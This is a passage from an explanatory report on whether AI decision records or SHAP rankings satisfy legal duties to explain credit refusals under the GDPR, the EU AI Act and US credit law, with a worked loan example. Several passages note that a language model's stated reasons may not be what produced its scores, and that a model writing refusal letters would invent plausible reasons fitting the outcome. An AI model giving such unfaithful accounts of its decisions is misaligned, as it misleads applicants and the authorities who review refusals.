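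Jansen and Pehlke did not test their records with users in either of their papers. The studies by He and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues did not include a filled-in decision table, and neither did the 29 tasks that Fok and Weld reviewed, so their results can't show whether people judge better with a table than with attributions.

A direct comparison would need decisions with a known right answer and AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Every participant would see the same cases and the same advice. One group would get no explanation, another a list of attributions and a third a decision table. Researchers could measure how often people rejected wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice and how long they took. A fourth group could get a table with a source beside each score, because sources helped in the study by Kim and colleagues.

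Researchers could also put different errors in the tables, such as a wrong total, a false price, a missing option or a benefit score that is too high. People should be able to find the wrong total with a calculator and the false price with the supplier's quote. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that they would have much more trouble with the inflated benefit score unless they had outside evidence to compare it with.

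## Would such a record satisfy a legal duty to explain?

A bank that refuses a loan may have a legal duty to explain the refusal, whether or not the explanation helps anyone judge if the refusal was right. This duty comes from data protection law and the AI Act in the EU, and from credit law in the United States. These laws have different requirements, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

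### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

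The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

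Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but CK received nothing more. A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must hand over. That court's expert recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

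The Court of Justice set a different standard in February 2025, when it held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

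The Court left it to the Vienna court to apply this standard to CK's case, which concerned a credit score rather than a language model's output. But the standard requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of a different procedure would not meet it, whatever technology the company uses.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry group Leaseurope points out. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

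Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on an AI system's score. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions might not apply to that refusal. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems such as credit scoring, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change.

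However, someone refused a loan today may not be able to use it. The rules on which systems count as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's start date, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank could argue that the exemption covers every loan system in use in December 2026. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which sections to postpone and did not postpone Article 86. The bank's argument looks stronger because the exemption refers to the whole regulation, but this is a reading of the text, not a court ruling.

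The text also leaves open how detailed an explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision effectively. BEUC is a campaign group, but its position matches the purpose the Court of Justice gave for the GDPR right.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

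The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender to tell a refused applicant either the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The duty applies whether a person or software makes the decision, and the lender does not have to describe its procedure.

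The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published guidance on how this duty applies to AI. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any part of their credit decisions. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms for refusal notices.

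The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them in June 2026. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, by the National Consumer Law Center's count (NCLC, 2025). But withdrawing guidance does not repeal an act of Congress or a regulation, so a lender that uses AI must still give specific reasons. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court, though judges may not find them persuasive.

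### One refused loan under each rule

None of these rules mentions SHAP or decision records, so applying them to either is a matter of inference. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on affordability, repayment record and job stability, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A language model reads one application and gives it scores of 4, 3 and 8. Code then calculates the total:

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.5

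The bank lends only at 5 or above, so the software rejects the loan. A second bank uses a neural network and rejects the same applicant, with recent defaults and low income at the top of its SHAP ranking.

| Rule | Decision record | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably close to enough, if code calculated the refusal from the scores | Probably not enough without a description of the procedure |
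| AI Act, Article 86 | Contains the main elements, but the bank must add what role the AI system played | Contains some of the main elements, and the bank must add the rest and the system's role |
| US credit law | Probably enough, if it names the specific facts that lowered the scores | Probably enough, if the ranking accurately reflects what the model relied on |

*The procedure actually applied.* The first bank's record seems to suit the GDPR well because it shows the criteria, the weights and the required total, and is short enough for an applicant to follow. But if the language model produced the refusal itself, the decision may not have followed from the table, in which case the bank would be describing a procedure it had not applied. A record with hundreds of ratings, which Vester's method can produce, would need a summary, because the Court rejected a detailed description of every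 step.

The record also doesn't fully explain how the applicant's data led to the scores. The bank could truthfully say, "A language model read your application and rated its affordability 4 out of 10," but that hardly explains how it used the applicant's income. The model's stated reason might explain this, but it may not be what produced the 4. Nobody can yet say whether a court would accept an explanation that stops at the score.

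The bank can at least state exactly which data it gave the model. If the prompt left out the postcode, the bank can say so, although the model might still have guessed the area from other details. If code calculated the affordability score, the bank could explain that step completely.

The second bank's SHAP ranking shows which data mattered compared with other people's records. It doesn't show that the network estimated a risk of default, or that the bank refuses anyone above a certain risk. The bank could add both facts to the letter in two sentences, but they would not correct a misleading attribution, such as the score of zero for a mortgage that had decided the outcome.

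*What would have changed the result.* The first bank's record shows that an affordability score of 5 would have raised the total to 5.0 and secured the loan. But applicants know their income, not their affordability score. To find how much more income would raise the score from 4 to 5, the bank would have to rerun the language model with different incomes, several times for each because the scores vary. The second bank would need only one run of its neural network per income, provided the network always gives the same output for the same input. A counterfactual explanation is closest to what the Court suggested, but neither a decision record nor a SHAP ranking automatically contains one.

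US law suits SHAP better, because a lender can turn the features that contributed most to a refusal into a short list of principal reasons. The lender still has to choose an attribution method, and different methods can rank different features first.

The main reason drawn from the decision record depends on what the application is compared with. Compared with a perfect application, this one loses 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 points on affordability and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on repayment record, so affordability comes first. If the average applicant scores 6 on affordability and 8 on repayment record, this applicant loses 1.0 point and 1.5 points against that average, so repayment record comes first. The bank would need to choose one comparison in advance; otherwise, it could pick whichever reason sounded better.

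"Affordability" is also a vague reason for a refusal. "Your rent and existing instalments leave you 80 euros a month" is specific, and the applicant can check it. It would still be inaccurate if the model had based its score on something else.

*The role of the AI system.* If a loan officer had made the final decision, Article 86 could be the more relevant EU rule. Both banks would then have to explain what the officer received from the AI system and what the officer did with it. A table of scores or a list of attributions would not include this unless the bank also recorded the officer's part. If the officer overrode the system or knew something that was not in the application, the table and the list would both omit a main element of the decision.

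### Refusal letters written by a language model

Articles 15 and 86 do not distinguish between a letter written by an employee and one written by a language model. If the model only puts an accurate record or ranking into plain words, and the bank checks the result, the letter could help meet the GDPR's requirement of clear and plain language.

A language model given only the application and the outcome has to guess the reasons, and the models Geng and colleagues tested this way mostly guessed wrong. A letter based on such guesses would probably fail under all three rules, since it would describe neither the procedure the bank applied nor the factors it relied on.

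CK had reason to doubt the explanation she was given because it contradicted the refusal. A letter from a language model would be harder to challenge, because the model would generate reasons that fit the outcome. A data protection authority could compare the letter with the scores and calculations behind the refusal, if the bank had kept them, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its investigation.
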